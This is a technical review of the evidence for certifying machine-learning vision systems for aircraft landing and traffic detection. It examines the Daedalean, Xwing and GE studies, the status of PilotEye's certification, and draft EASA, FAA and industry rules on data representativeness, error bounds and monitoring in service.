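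3. Another network, the extractor, receives a crop of 128 by 128 pixels around the selected runway. It estimates six numbers that describe the runway's outline, such as the angle between its sides.
4. A fixed formula converts these numbers into the aircraft's position and attitude relative to the runway.
5. A Kalman filter, which combines noisy measurements with a model of how the aircraft moves, smooths the result. The system then shows the pilot how far the aircraft is from the correct path.

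A single camera can't distinguish a narrow runway nearby from a wide one farther away, so the formula also needs the runway's width, which comes from a database. If the stored width is 10% too large, the calculated distance and height are too, but the angles stay correct.

The extractor consists of four networks of the same design, each with about 2.25 million weights, trained from different random starting weights. Each network estimates the six numbers and its uncertainty about them. The system averages the estimates and adds the spread between them to the uncertainty. It can also draw the estimated outline over the camera image. If the outline fits the runway and the stored width is right, the calculated position is right too, so a pilot can check the result without understanding the network.

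Balduzzi and colleagues also tested which parts of the image the extractor uses by blurring either the runway or everything around it. On the three approaches they examined, blurring the runway usually increased the errors much more than blurring the surroundings. But at Buochs in Switzerland, the network made more use of the surroundings close to the runway.

### The training data and their gaps

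Annotators marked runways by hand in more than 200,000 real images from 14 airports in Europe and the United States, spending about 20 seconds on each. Daedalean added 30,000 synthetic images. A 90-second approach produces 540 images, so the real images correspond to roughly 370 approaches. Random changes to brightness, rotation and viewpoint expanded the training set to about 100 million images without adding any new runways.

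To measure coverage, Balduzzi and colleagues divided each of three position parameters into ten intervals, which gives 1,000 boxes. About 700 of these, or 70%, contained at least one image. This percentage depends on the number of intervals, and would be 100% with only one per parameter. The measure also leaves out weather, light and the appearance of the runway, which they examined separately. They found too few images in bad weather and none of runways wider than 50 metres, and they found that images with desert backgrounds were needed. They concluded that the data are "not complete enough", as they had expected for a project of this size.

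They explain that the empty boxes correspond to dangerous flight situations, such as a steep approach from far to one side. The danger is a good reason not to collect flight data there, but the system's stated limits include these combinations. The developer would have to fill the boxes with synthetic images or exclude the combinations from the operational design domain.

Representativeness received less attention. Balduzzi and colleagues write that the data should match the operational distribution and that a developer should estimate this distribution before certification, but they did not estimate it themselves. Most of their images show ordinary approach angles, which they consider a good sign, but they did not make the comparison on which van Dijk's argument depends.

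### Errors on unfamiliar runways

The project had no test set, because the system was still in design and collecting one would have cost too much. Balduzzi and colleagues used the validation images instead, which tends to make results look too good. The table shows results for five of the six validation sets, which had about 2,000 images each, from a snapshot partway through training. The errors are in the height of the vanishing point in the image, where the sides of the runway would meet if extended.

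| Validation images | Median error (pixels) | Error exceeded in 5% of images | Errors within one reported standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real images from the training approaches | 1.6 | 16.8 | 73% |
| Other approaches, Buochs | 1.0 | 15.9 | 81% |
| Other approaches, Florida | 1.3 | 6.4 | 54% |
| Other approaches, Brno | 6.2 | 52.8 | 23% |
| Runways absent from training | 16.8 | 292.4 | 23% |

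The median error on unfamiliar runways was about ten times the median error on images from the training approaches. The network also greatly underestimated these errors. If its reported uncertainty were accurate, about 68% of errors would be within one standard deviation, but only 23% were. The same happened at Brno, whose runway was in the training data. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that the network had memorised features of the training runways and needed more runways, a simpler design or more varied copies of the images.

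### What the generalisation guarantee covers

To derive a guarantee for the extractor, Balduzzi and colleagues divided each error by the uncertainty the networks reported for it. If the reported uncertainty were perfectly accurate, the results would follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In the validation data they used for the guarantee, the standard deviation ranged from 0.51 to 0.73 across the six outputs, so the reported uncertainty was on average too large. The bell curve fitted well in the middle but less well for extreme errors.

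They then assumed a normal distribution and calculated limits for its mean and standard deviation. For the height of the vanishing point, the mean lies between 0.059 and 0.117 and the standard deviation between 0.554 and 0.845. The probability that the sample was unrepresentative for any of the six outputs is 10⁻⁷.

These limits are far tighter than the data justify. The calculation assumes a million test images "for the sake of the example", but the six validation sets together contain only about 12,000. It also treats every image as independent. The next table applies the same formula for the mean to other image counts.

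| What counts as an independent example | Number | Margin for the mean, in reported standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Each of a million images, as assumed | 1,000,000 | ±0.03 |
| Each image in the validation sets | 12,000 | ±0.26 |
| Each approach in a million images | 1,850 | ±0.67 |
| Each approach, if the validation images came from whole approaches | 22 | ±6.1 |

The margin in the last row allows the average error to be six times the uncertainty that the system reports, so the guarantee would be useless.

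Balduzzi and colleagues also left one runway out of the calculation because the errors there were clearly biased, probably for lack of training data. They disclose the omission and explain that the bias would have distorted their later analysis of the filter. But the guarantee applies only to runways like those that remained, and a pilot approaching a new airport can't know in advance whether its runway is like them.

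Balduzzi and colleagues also examined how long errors persist from one image to the next. The usual measure is the *integrated autocorrelation time*, the number of consecutive images that carry as much information as one independent image. If it were 12 images, or two seconds of video, the million images would be equivalent to about 83,000 independent ones, and the margin would grow from 0.03 to 0.10. This corrects for errors that fade within seconds, but an error caused by a wrong runway width or an unfamiliar airport lasts for the whole approach, and the filter can't average it away.

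Even a valid limit on the mean and standard deviation does not establish a failure rate. If the errors followed the bell curve exactly, one larger than six reported standard deviations would occur less than once in 100 billion images, but the curve fits worst for errors that large. Under the zero-failure rule, a million independent images without such an error would show only that its probability is below three in a million.

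### Hazards, fault trees and the data they would need

The severity of a failure depends on how the aircraft uses the guidance. Balduzzi and colleagues classify wrong guidance without a warning as major when a pilot is watching the runway in good weather, and as catastrophic when an autopilot follows the guidance and no independent system checks it. The guidance function therefore needs level C development in the first case and level A in the second.

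On the FAA's scale for large aeroplanes, a major condition may occur about once in 100,000 flight hours, though the FAA accepts higher rates for the smallest aircraft. If an aircraft makes one approach every two hours, the zero-failure rule requires 150,000 approaches without an error that causes a major condition, or 1.5 billion for a catastrophic condition. Balduzzi and colleagues estimate that collecting a million images would take 46 hours of flight with a runway in view, and that 20 annotators would need about six weeks to label them. At that rate, the same team would need more than nine years to annotate the 81 million images from 150,000 approaches.

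Fault trees could reduce this burden if other components reliably caught the network's errors. The study contains two, both for failures that occurred during the test flights. In the tree for wrong guidance, the possible causes include:

- a position that the system has extrapolated after losing the runway
- incorrect runway dimensions in the database
- a lock on the wrong runway, or on an object that isn't a runway
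- a wrong selection by the crew.

A failure of the warning function must coincide with one of these causes. The trees show what a developer has to measure, but they contain no probabilities and so give no failure rate for the system.

Balduzzi and colleagues assign runway detection to level D even for autonomous landing, because another system can take over if the detector finds no runway. But if the detector locks on to the wrong runway, the aircraft could receive wrong guidance, which they rate as catastrophic in autonomous landing if it goes undetected.

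The system has a monitor that rejects an image if the reported uncertainty is too high. Balduzzi and colleagues tested the monitor on ordinary runway images and on crops in which the detector had mistaken something else for a runway. At the chosen threshold, they report a recall of 96.4% and a precision of 98.6%. Recall rises as the threshold becomes more lenient, so it must mean the share of genuine runway images that the monitor accepts. Precision is then the share of accepted images that show a runway, and the other 1.4% were false detections. In service, the share of false detections among accepted images would depend on how often the detector makes such mistakes.

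The test covered only one kind of out-of-distribution input, crops without a runway. Crops that show an unusual-looking runway may be more dangerous. At Brno and on the unfamiliar runways, the network's reported uncertainty was too small for its errors, so a monitor that relies on this uncertainty may accept images it should reject.

### The Florida flights

On 31 March 2021, a Cessna 182 carrying the system made two flights along the Atlantic coast of Florida, with two FAA observers invited to join. Future Transport News' *Land Safely! Daedalean's Visual Landing System* (2021) presents a Daedalean video of eight landings from one day in Florida that month. AVweb (2022) summarised the tests as showing "robust performance" on trained and untrained runways, but the full record is more mixed.

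| Flight | Runway | Approaches in the training data | Test approaches | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sebastian 10 | 25 | 4 | Two normal; brief loss of the runway in two with hard turns |
| 1 | Vero Beach 12L | none | 4 | Two normal; no lock on the intended runway in two |
| 1 | Melbourne 9L | 4 | 1 | Normal, on a steep 8-degree path |
| 2 | Vero Beach 12R | none | 3 | Guidance in all three; distance and height slightly too low in one |
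| 2 | Sebastian 23 | 2 | 7 | Guidance began closer to the runway as the light faded |
| 2 | Melbourne 9L | 4 | 1 | No guidance; too dark and outside the stated limits |

The two flights included 20 approaches, nine on the first and eleven on the second. The study's summary gives 18, probably because it leaves out the two final landings at Melbourne. The appendix also shows 20, but assigns eleven to the first flight and nine to the second.

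This mismatch could also affect the safety assessment. According to the main text, the system did not lock on to the intended runway on the sixth and eighth approaches of the first flight because a parallel runway came into view first. It detected that its uncertainty was too high and gave no guidance. According to the appendix, on the sixth and eighth approaches of the flight labelled as the second, the system tracked something outside the runway and gave wrong guidance. If the captions swapped the flights, as the numbers of approaches suggest, these are conflicting accounts of the same events. The study's hazard analysis rates missing guidance as minor and unannounced wrong guidance as major.

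On runways that were not in its training data, the system failed to lock on to the intended runway in two of seven approaches. If the approaches were independent, the true failure rate could be as high as 66% at 95% confidence. All seven took place at one airport on one day, so the failure rate at other airports is even less certain.

The aircraft also carried an early version of the system. Its computer was slower than the planned one, and the out-of-distribution monitor was switched off because it was unfinished. Balduzzi and colleagues report that the later version easily recognises the false tracks described in the appendix. This is useful evidence that they fixed a known fault, but these flights did not test the monitor.

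### Xwing's certification set

Daedalean had no separate test set, but one is central to the framework that Durand and colleagues developed at Xwing and Stanford in 2023. After each flight campaign, a certification team holds back some of the real images, which the developers never see. The developers submit a finished model, and the team tests it on these images and reports the results. If the model fails, the team may describe the general kind of failure but must not release the images for retraining.

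The framework also makes training repeatable. Durand and colleagues kept the training records they recommend to developers and ran the training software in deterministic mode. They identify each version of the data by a hash, a short code computed from the content that changes if anyone alters the data. In principle, an auditor could repeat the training from the recorded images and obtain the same weights. This would confirm that no certification images had contributed to the weights, but it would not make the test set larger or more representative.

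The certification set contains 3,488 real images. The figure 9 beside it in the study's table is the number of flights that produced them. (The rows add up to 64 flights, although the table gives a total of 65.) Durand and colleagues keep all images from one landing together when they divide the data, which acknowledges that they are not independent. The Hoeffding margin and the zero-failure rule give very different results for images and flights:

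| Independent unit | Number | Hoeffding margin | Highest failure probability compatible with no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 3,488 | 2.1 percentage points | 0.09% |
| Flight | 9 | 41 percentage points | 28% |

In their example, the runway detector may fail on no more than 0.01% of approaches. Neither row meets this limit, and the figure counted by flight is almost 3,000 times too high. The framework allows repeated rounds of testing, which would widen the margins further. Durand and colleagues report no score for the certification set, but on the validation images the detector had an average precision of 0.89 for the box around the runway and 0.99 for its corners.

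Xwing deliberately trains its vision system on every runway where the aircraft is expected to land, including those at alternate airports, and calls this "healthy" overfitting. The restriction is sensible given Daedalean's large errors on unfamiliar runways, provided that the operational design domain lists the permitted runways. Xwing's cargo airline served 65 airports at the time. If each of the nine test flights contributed one landing, the certification set covers at most nine of those airports.

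### A failure probability from simulated approaches

Durand and colleagues do not rely on the certification set alone to estimate the failure probability. They use a *statistical verifier*, which searches simulated conditions for failures:

1. The engineer describes the operational design domain with a few parameters and states how likely each value is.
2. The verifier picks a combination of values, generates the image and records whether the detector fails.
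3. It fits a simple statistical model that predicts failure for combinations it hasn't tried.
4. It uses this model to choose the next combinations, so that it needs fewer simulations than random testing.
5. It adds up the predicted failures, weighted by how likely the conditions are.

The example has only two parameters, the steepness of the approach and the distance to the runway. After 33 rounds, the estimated failure probability was 5.8 × 10⁻³, or 58 times the limit. Durand and colleagues had deliberately stopped early to show what a developer could do next. One remedy is to use the detector only within 2 nautical miles of the runway, which they suggest would meet the requirement.

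The estimate depends heavily on the assumed distribution of distances. Durand and colleagues make short distances much more likely than long ones, so only 18% of cases lie beyond 2 nautical miles. An aircraft that approaches at constant speed from 4 nautical miles spends half its time beyond 2 nautical miles. If distances were weighted by the time spent at them, failures at 3 nautical miles would count more than three times as much. Finding more failures in simulation would not correct an error in the assumed distribution.

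Each simulated case is also a single image at one distance, while the requirement applies to a whole approach. To compare them, the developer would need to simulate complete approaches and include the program that tracks the runway from image to image. A statistical model with two parameters may also miss failures caused by other factors, such as a shadow or worn markings. Durand and colleagues propose repeating selected simulated cases in real flight, which could reveal such gaps in the simulator.

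### GE's runway-alignment study

In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues at GE (2026) start instead with the safety argument and ask what evidence it would need. Their example, prepared for the FAA, is a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the centreline after touchdown.

Three cameras, on the nose and both wings, would each have an input filter and a network. Each network would estimate the aircraft's sideways position and heading. The flight management system, which calculates the steering, would compare the three results and send commands to the autopilot. Paul and colleagues assume level A because wrong steering could be catastrophic.

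The data, much more modest than the design, are public images from Stanford, made in the X-Plane simulator with one camera on the right wing of a Cessna Caravan on a single runway. The set has 179,327 training images and 26,396 test images. The network's designers reduced each image to an 8-by-16 grid of brightness values to keep the network simple enough for formal verification. The table shows the test loss, which combines the squared errors in position and heading, so lower is better.

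| Trained on | Morning | Afternoon | Overcast | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 2.3 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Afternoon | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Overcast | 2.6 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 78.5 |
| Night | 69.6 | 71.1 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All four | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

Training on all four conditions gave the best result at night, better than training on night images alone. But the loss at night was still four to six times as high as in the other conditions. If the loss is measured in square metres and square degrees, and half of it comes from position, the typical sideways error at night would be about 2.8 metres. In tests of Boeing's TaxiNet, the aircraft had to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

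### Intent, correctness and innocuity

Paul and colleagues build their argument on the *Overarching Properties*, which the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative way to approve software that existing standards don't suit. A product must have three properties:

- *Intent*: the specified behaviour is correct and complete compared with what the customer and other stakeholders want.
- *Correctness*: the product behaves as specified under all foreseeable operating conditions.
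- *Innocuity*: any part of the product that the specification doesn't require has no unacceptable effect.

Innocuity replaces the rule that every line of code must trace to a requirement. Engineers can't identify the unnecessary parts of a neural network, so Paul and colleagues base their argument on its possible failures. The safety assessment must identify every way the network could contribute to an unacceptable effect, and a requirement on the network or on downstream equipment must prevent or contain each one. If both conditions are met, no part of the network can cause an unacceptable effect.

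The reasoning is valid, but the premise that engineers have found every failure is very strong. Paul and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to prove for real-world systems and that their own list is not exhaustive. They count a wrong answer to a normal but previously unseen image as a failure to be contained, even if the network has met all its requirements. They go further than van Dijk, who emphasizes data, because they assume that even suitable data will leave some errors.

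Foreseeable operating conditions serve the same purpose here as an operational design domain, but they also include known abnormal conditions and the system's internal state. Paul and colleagues want customers, safety engineers, AI developers and regulators to agree on these conditions at several levels of detail. For the runway system, they specify only the four kinds of light and weather in its data.

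| Premise | Support in the study |
|---|---|
| The requirements are complete and correct | Examples only; they ask for heading but not sideways position, and set no limit on the error |
| The development data suit the operating conditions | Simulated images of one runway, with poor results at night |
| An input filter blocks unsuitable images | Assumed; how to define "unsuitable" is an open question |
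| The network meets its requirements on separate data | Test losses, but no required accuracy to compare them with |
| Images receive the same processing in training and in flight | Assumed; a separate approval would have to show it |
| Engineers have identified every failure condition | A partial hazard analysis |
| The flight management system contains wrong outputs | A written requirement, but no built or tested system |

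The evidence therefore mainly shows how one network performs on simulated images. The premises about protection in flight are assumptions or plans. This is reasonable for a study of how to construct an argument, but it means the level A rating describes a design goal.

The requirement for containing wrong outputs can also miss errors when two networks make the same mistake. The flight management system must report a failure when all three position estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles, but two matching wrong estimates would not trigger a report. Three networks trained on the same images could easily make the same mistake at night, when darkness affects all three cameras. Paul and colleagues have data from only one camera position, so they could not measure how often the networks would fail together.

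The ten-cycle delay also needs to be specified in seconds. At one cycle a second, the rate at which the simulator recorded its images, an aircraft rolling at 30 metres a second would travel 300 metres before the warning. Paul and colleagues say they chose three cameras as a simple illustration and that other solutions are possible. They also leave open how to calculate a failure probability for a network and how to test whether a data set is representative, so the GE argument lacks the same numbers as Daedalean's.

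### What flights add to laboratory tests

The Florida flights exposed faults that no set of runway images would have revealed. The distance error at Vero Beach came from a slightly wrong runway width in the database. The brief losses during hard turns occurred because the slow computer could run the detector only once every 1.4 seconds, and between runs the system had to estimate where the runway had moved in the image. Between airports, a part of the flight that a test set made up only of approaches would leave out, the system briefly mistook a river with two bridges for a runway because the bridges looked like the two ends.

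The FAA pilots reported that in the evening they could see the runway when the system did not detect it. The camera had a fixed aperture and a maximum exposure of five milliseconds, which limited the light it received. Without the pilots' reports, a developer looking at the dark recorded images could conclude that the runway was invisible.

Flight tests are less useful for measuring small errors when the reference positions are inaccurate. Balduzzi and colleagues compared the system's estimates with satellite positions, which they assigned an uncertainty of 10 metres, so some of the apparent error may come from the reference. All 20 approaches also took place on the same day, so they sampled only that day's weather.

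Recording ordinary service flights would be a practical way to collect more approaches. Xwing's airline made more than 400 flights a week in 2023. If the detector ran on each flight without influencing the pilot, the fleet would record 30,000 approaches in about 75 weeks. If the detector never failed and the approaches were independent, that number would be enough to support the failure limit of 0.01% per approach in Durand and colleagues' example. The 150,000 approaches needed for a major failure condition on the large-aeroplane scale would take about seven years.

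Such recordings would come from the operational distribution, at least for that airline and its routes. Developers could also replay them through each new version of the network, because the earlier version did not affect the path the pilot flew. Once an autopilot follows the network, an error changes the aircraft's path and therefore the next images, so developers need new flights or a simulator that can reproduce this effect to test each new version.

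## Certification records and draft rules

As of early December 2026, neither EASA nor the FAA appears to have certified a learned system for a safety-critical function in civil aircraft. The best-documented attempt is PilotEye, a traffic detector that Daedalean developed with Avidyne. Avidyne applied for approval in December 2021, and the project has since shown what kinds of evidence the two authorities want. Neither the project nor the authorities' draft rules yet make clear how much data they would accept as sufficient.

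### PilotEye's application and target dates

PilotEye uses three cameras, one facing forward and one on each side, and a neural network to detect other aircraft. It is most useful for traffic that transmits no position, such as some gliders. The system only advises, so the pilot still has to look outside and decide what to do. The trade publication AIN (2022) reported that Avidyne had applied to the FAA for a supplemental type certificate, which approves a modification to an existing aircraft design, and had arranged for EASA to certify the product at the same time.

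In April 2022 the FAA wrote an issue paper for the project and EASA wrote a certification review item, according to the company timeline in Daedalean's *Robust & Safe*. Authorities write such documents when a project raises a question that existing rules don't settle, and use them to record how the applicant may show compliance. The timeline doesn't give the contents of either document, so outsiders can't tell what the authorities required of the data.

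Daedalean sought level C, the level for software that could cause a major failure condition, and expected approval in 2023. It planned to certify landing guidance at level C the same year and raise it to level B in 2024, so that the system could land the aircraft in an emergency. Warwick's *Machine Learning Advances Toward Certification For Cockpit Use* later gave the end of 2024 or early 2025 as the target for PilotEye. By June 2025 the target was the end of that year, according to AIN's *Situational Intelligence Empowering Pilots, Enabling Uncrewed Flight* (2025), which Daedalean sponsored. The traffic detector was still due to be the company's first certified product.

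There are now two versions, PilotEye for aeroplanes and Ailumina Vista for helicopters. Daedalean applied to EASA separately for Ailumina Vista. In August 2025 the Dutch company Destinus announced that it would buy Daedalean. Aviation Week's *Destinus Acquires Perciv AI, Deepening Vertical Integration* describes Destinus as a developer of missiles and drones. Defence work was already important to Daedalean, whose first customer for the helicopter version was military.

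The most recent progress report seems to be *Daedalean PilotEye*, which AOPA, the American pilots' association, published in October 2025. The project had passed two of its four audits by then. Daedalean doesn't seem to have announced an approval or a cancellation since, and the third target date passed almost a year ago.

### What the auditors have examined

Sylvain Alarie, Daedalean's vice president of engineering, explained the four audits in an interview with Aerospace Testing International in June 2025:

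1. The authorities check the company's plan for certifying the product.
2. They check the requirements and the design, and whether the company followed its plan.
3. They examine the verification of the software, the hardware and the model, about three quarters of which should be complete.
4. They confirm that the company has finished the remaining tests and fixed the faults it found.

EASA and FAA staff attend the audits together, which Alarie called "pretty rare". Daedalean passed the two audits that cover the plan and the design. The third audit covers most of the test results, so no public record shows that either authority has accepted a particular set of test data as representative.

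Alarie says the company must show, as part of its evidence, that the training and verification data come from two independent databases. For training, engineers also paste real pictures of aircraft into real scenes to vary the encounters and lighting. A network could learn to recognise traces of the pasting instead of the aircraft, which is one reason to verify it on real encounters. Alarie also says that real data are needed in the end. Most of the certification evidence will still come from simulation and ground tests, with some flights to confirm how pilots use the system.

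Daedalean built a full Robinson R44 helicopter cabin with a wrap-around screen to find out whether the alerts help pilots or distract them, which EASA also has to assess. Pilots from outside the company get basic training, fly increasingly difficult scenarios and rate the system. These trials can show that an alert is useful when it comes, but they include far too few scenarios to measure how often the network misses an aircraft.

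Daedalean's chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, said in an interview for *Inside Daedalean's push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era* (Scerri, 2025) that the company had divided the world into regions and was flying across Europe and the United States to collect data, over terrain from deserts to mountains. Collecting data by region is a sensible way to improve coverage, but region is a crude category. Smyers and colleagues found that a traffic detector lost far more accuracy in one unfamiliar region than in another.

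The regions where data are collected also have to match where customers fly. AIN (2025) reported that Daedalean was working to install the technology in helicopters of the Brazilian operator Helisul. If all the data come from Europe and the United States, flights over Brazilian forest or cities would be a distribution shift. Daedalean could avoid this by collecting data in Brazil or by leaving Brazil out of the first operational design domain.

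Potential customers are waiting for the outcome. According to Alarie, they are comfortable with the hardware and the conventional software, but worry that EASA might block the machine learning part after they have invested in it.

### A runway alert that probably isn't machine learning

In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected EASA's first AI applications to be runway-overrun alerting, followed by traffic detection, within twelve months. EASA approved a runway-overrun alerting system for Embraer's E2 airliners in July 2026. It monitors the landing and warns the crew if the aircraft may run off the end of the runway.

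AIN's *Runway Overrun System Approved for Embraer’s E2 Airliner by EASA* (2026) mentions "predictive algorithms" but not machine learning. Ordinary software can predict a stopping distance from speed, height and runway length, so this approval isn't evidence that EASA has accepted a learned function. EASA's summary of its AI work, written for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, lists guidance, research and draft rules as recent results, but no approved product.

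### What EASA asks of the data

The authorities and standards bodies are working on several documents at once:

| Document | Status | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 2 | Published March 2024 | Machine learning that assists people or works with them |
| EASA's proposed rules, NPA 2025-07 | Published November 2025; comments closed March 2026 | General specifications for trustworthy AI |
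| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Published June 2026; comments closed August 2026 | Adds more techniques and advanced automation |
| Industry standard ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft; publication planned for 31 December 2026 | Frozen models trained on labelled data, up to level C |
| FAA Roadmap for AI Safety Assurance | Published 2024 | The agency's plan for assuring AI |

Issue 2 is EASA's most detailed published guidance for applicants, though EASA says in it that the paper "does not constitute at this stage definitive or detailed guidance". The agency can still apply it to a particular project through a certification review item. PilotEye's review item dates from April 2022, when the only edition was the first, published in December 2021.

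EASA sorts applications by how people and the system share the work. At Level 1 the system assists a person, at Level 2 the two cooperate, and at Level 3 the system may operate with little or no human intervention. This scale is separate from the design assurance level, which depends on the consequences of a failure. A traffic detector that only advises the pilot is at Level 1 but can need development to design assurance level C.

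Issue 2 lists the completeness and representativeness of data among the main challenges. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) interprets EASA's guidelines as requiring applicants to demonstrate complete coverage of the operational design domain. Whether coverage is complete depends on how finely the applicant divides the domain, as Daedalean's 1,000 boxes for the landing system illustrated. The agency's guidance also calls for the quantified bounds on generalisation discussed in the statistical sections.

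None of these descriptions gives a numerical threshold for representativeness. In the September 2026 summary, EASA (2026) suggests that authorities ask applicants how their data sets were "selected, labelled, protected and representative", and whether the evidence covers "normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions". It gives no figure for either. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* states that EASA doesn't specify the tools and processes for meeting its objectives. An applicant therefore has to propose a measure and persuade the agency that the result is good enough.

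A fixed threshold would be easier to check, but it could make a detector look more reliable than it is. Suppose a rule required the share of each condition in the test data to be within one percentage point of its share in service. Test data with fog on 1% of approaches would then pass even if 2% of real approaches were foggy. For the detector in the earlier example, which fails on 10% of foggy approaches and 0.01% of clear ones, the measured error rate would be 0.11% and the real one 0.21%. A useful threshold would have to be stricter for conditions in which the detector performs badly, and the developer knows which those are only after testing.

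### The proposed rules

NPA 2025-07 is the first step towards binding requirements. EASA wrote it partly in response to the European Union's AI Act and expects the new rules to maintain the current level of safety. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), the proposal sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. A second proposal will apply them to individual areas of aviation. The terms of reference for the work cover regulations on pilot licensing, air traffic control, aerodromes and air taxis, among others.

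According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the proposal introduces requirements that apply to any technology, rather than adapting existing regulations. These requirements cover transparency, human oversight and safety throughout a system's life. The proposal also includes requirements on data governance. As of September 2026, EASA had not yet responded to the public comments, so it is not yet clear what commenters objected to or whether they questioned the data requirements.

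Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper adds guidance on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and knowledge. It also adds Level 3, which includes operations where the human user may be "either remotely present, or not present" (EASA, 2026). EASA is thus writing guidance for systems without a pilot, although it does not appear to have approved a learned system that only advises a pilot. Regulators need to prepare early, but they have little practical experience to draw on without an approved project.

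### The industry standard ARP6983/ED-324

Regulators often leave the technical detail to industry standards, as they did for ordinary software with DO-178C. Since 2019, SAE International and EUROCAE have been writing a joint standard for machine learning, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. Their August presentation to the FAA, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), describes the seventh draft.

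The first issue of the standard will cover only supervised learning, with the weights frozen before installation. It will apply to functions up to level C, so applicants can't use it if the safety assessment calls for level A or B. The committee presents the level limit as protection against the uncertainties of a new technology.

The standard could therefore apply to Daedalean's landing guidance when a pilot is watching the runway (level C), but not when an autopilot follows the guidance unchecked (level A). It would also exclude GE's runway alignment system and Daedalean's planned level B upgrade for emergency landings.

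The draft calls the part of the system that contains the model a *machine learning constituent*. It consists of one or more models and the data processing they need to run, and the applicant assures them as a single unit. For the runway detector, the constituent would include the program that crops and rescales the camera image, because the network can fail if that program prepares images differently in flight than in training. Existing standards still apply to the rest of the aircraft.

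The presentation says that an installed model is software that is either "correct and qualified" or "incorrect and not qualified". It also describes safety in machine learning in terms of performance thresholds and accepted errors. The two statements are compatible only if "correct" means that the model meets its stated error limit, which comes from the requirements for the whole system. By that definition, a detector that misses 1% of runways is correct if its requirement allows 2%. This meaning is weaker than the one in Rushby's argument, where correct software never fails, and it makes the applicant's estimate of the error rate far more important.

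The first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. The committee then planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication in June. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the document as a draft and now gives 31 December 2026 as the target. Supporting information and worked examples are due in June 2027. Applicants may therefore have the objectives for six months before they see how the committee would apply them to a real system.

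### The FAA's distinction between learned and learning systems

In its 2024 Roadmap for AI Safety Assurance, the FAA separates systems that have finished learning from systems that continue to learn in use. AOPA places PilotEye in the first group because its networks are fixed and updates take place during maintenance on the ground.

The distinction fits van Dijk's first premise. To certify a system that keeps learning in flight, the authority would have to approve the learning process and show that no sequence of inputs could make the model unsafe. Neither the draft industry standard nor any of the projects described here attempts this.

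Regulators still have to decide how to approve a system whose weights are frozen. The FAA, quoted in AIN, describes the difficulty as an implementation that is "learned, rather than designed". An industry speaker quoted in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* says the FAA prefers to start from individual uses and wants companies to "help teach the regulator" through successive projects. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the American and European approaches as complementary but still different. A shared project such as PilotEye is one way to bring them closer, and Gouverneur told AOPA that the two regulators watch each other's progress for this reason.

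### Recording inputs and detecting drift

Once a learned system is in service, the manufacturer can check whether real conditions match those in the test data. In its September 2026 summary, EASA tells authorities to ask how applicants will detect and manage "performance degradation, data drift" and unexpected behaviour after deployment. *Data drift* is a distribution shift that develops over time, for example when an airline opens new routes or a camera lens slowly clouds over.

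The manufacturer first has to decide what to record. The camera in Daedalean's landing study takes six 12-megapixel images a second. Uncompressed colour images at that rate would fill about 780 gigabytes per hour, so a practical system has to compress or select them. If the system saves only the images in which the network found something, the recordings will leave out cases the network missed. Saving a small random sample as well avoids this bias.

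Next, the manufacturer compares the recordings with what it expected. Suppose it assumed fog on 1% of approaches, but the real share has doubled to 2%. Over 1,000 approaches, the expected number of foggy ones rises from 10 to 20. An alarm set to go off at 18 or more foggy approaches would do so about 1% of the time if the share were still 1%, and about 70% of the time if it had doubled. The fleet of 100 aircraft from Rushby's calculation, with one approach every two flight hours, makes 1,000 approaches in two and a half days. Because fog affects many flights at once, a cautious manufacturer would compare whole seasons. For a condition expected on one approach in 100,000, detecting a doubling equally reliably takes a million approaches, or almost seven years of flying for that fleet.

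These checks find changes in the inputs. Finding errors also requires the correct answers, which are hard to get for a traffic detector. Daedalean's system already combines camera detections with the positions that many aircraft broadcast by radio through ADS-B and FLARM. If an aircraft broadcasts a position in clear view of the cameras and the detector never finds it in the images, the manufacturer has evidence of a missed detection.

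But this method can't measure how often the network misses aircraft that don't broadcast their positions, for which the cameras matter most because no other device reports them. Suppose 95% of the aircraft a pilot meets broadcast their positions, and the network misses 1% of those. The other 5% are mostly small gliders and balloons, and the network misses 20% of them. The recorded miss rate would be 1%, but the real rate would be almost 2% overall and 20% for aircraft that don't broadcast.

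### Re-approving a retrained model

If the recordings show a weakness, the developer can add the new images to the training data and retrain the model. This produces a different model, and Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* notes that retraining raises new certification questions. EASA's guidance already requires an analysis of any change to the approved software. Daedalean tests and validates each update before installing it. It doesn't yet use recordings from customers, but Gouverneur told Scerri that it might in future.

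The developer must not test the model on recordings used to retrain it, and the safest way to separate the two sets is by airport or by day of recording.

The old model's service record can support the new one to a limited extent. Whenever the new model is wrong, either the old model gave the same wrong answer or the two disagreed. Therefore

error rate of new model ≤ error rate of old model + share of cases in which they disagree.

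Suppose service experience shows that the old detector fails on fewer than one approach in 100,000, and the two versions disagree on one recorded approach in 1,000. The new detector's failure rate could then be as high as about 100 times the limit shown for the old one. Engineers can get a better bound by examining the disagreements by hand, of which there would be about 150 in 150,000 recorded approaches. If the new version was right in all of them, the zero-failure rule would limit its additional errors to about two in 100,000 approaches, or three in 100,000 in total. This takes far less work than labelling every recording, but it is valid only for the conditions in which the old detector flew.

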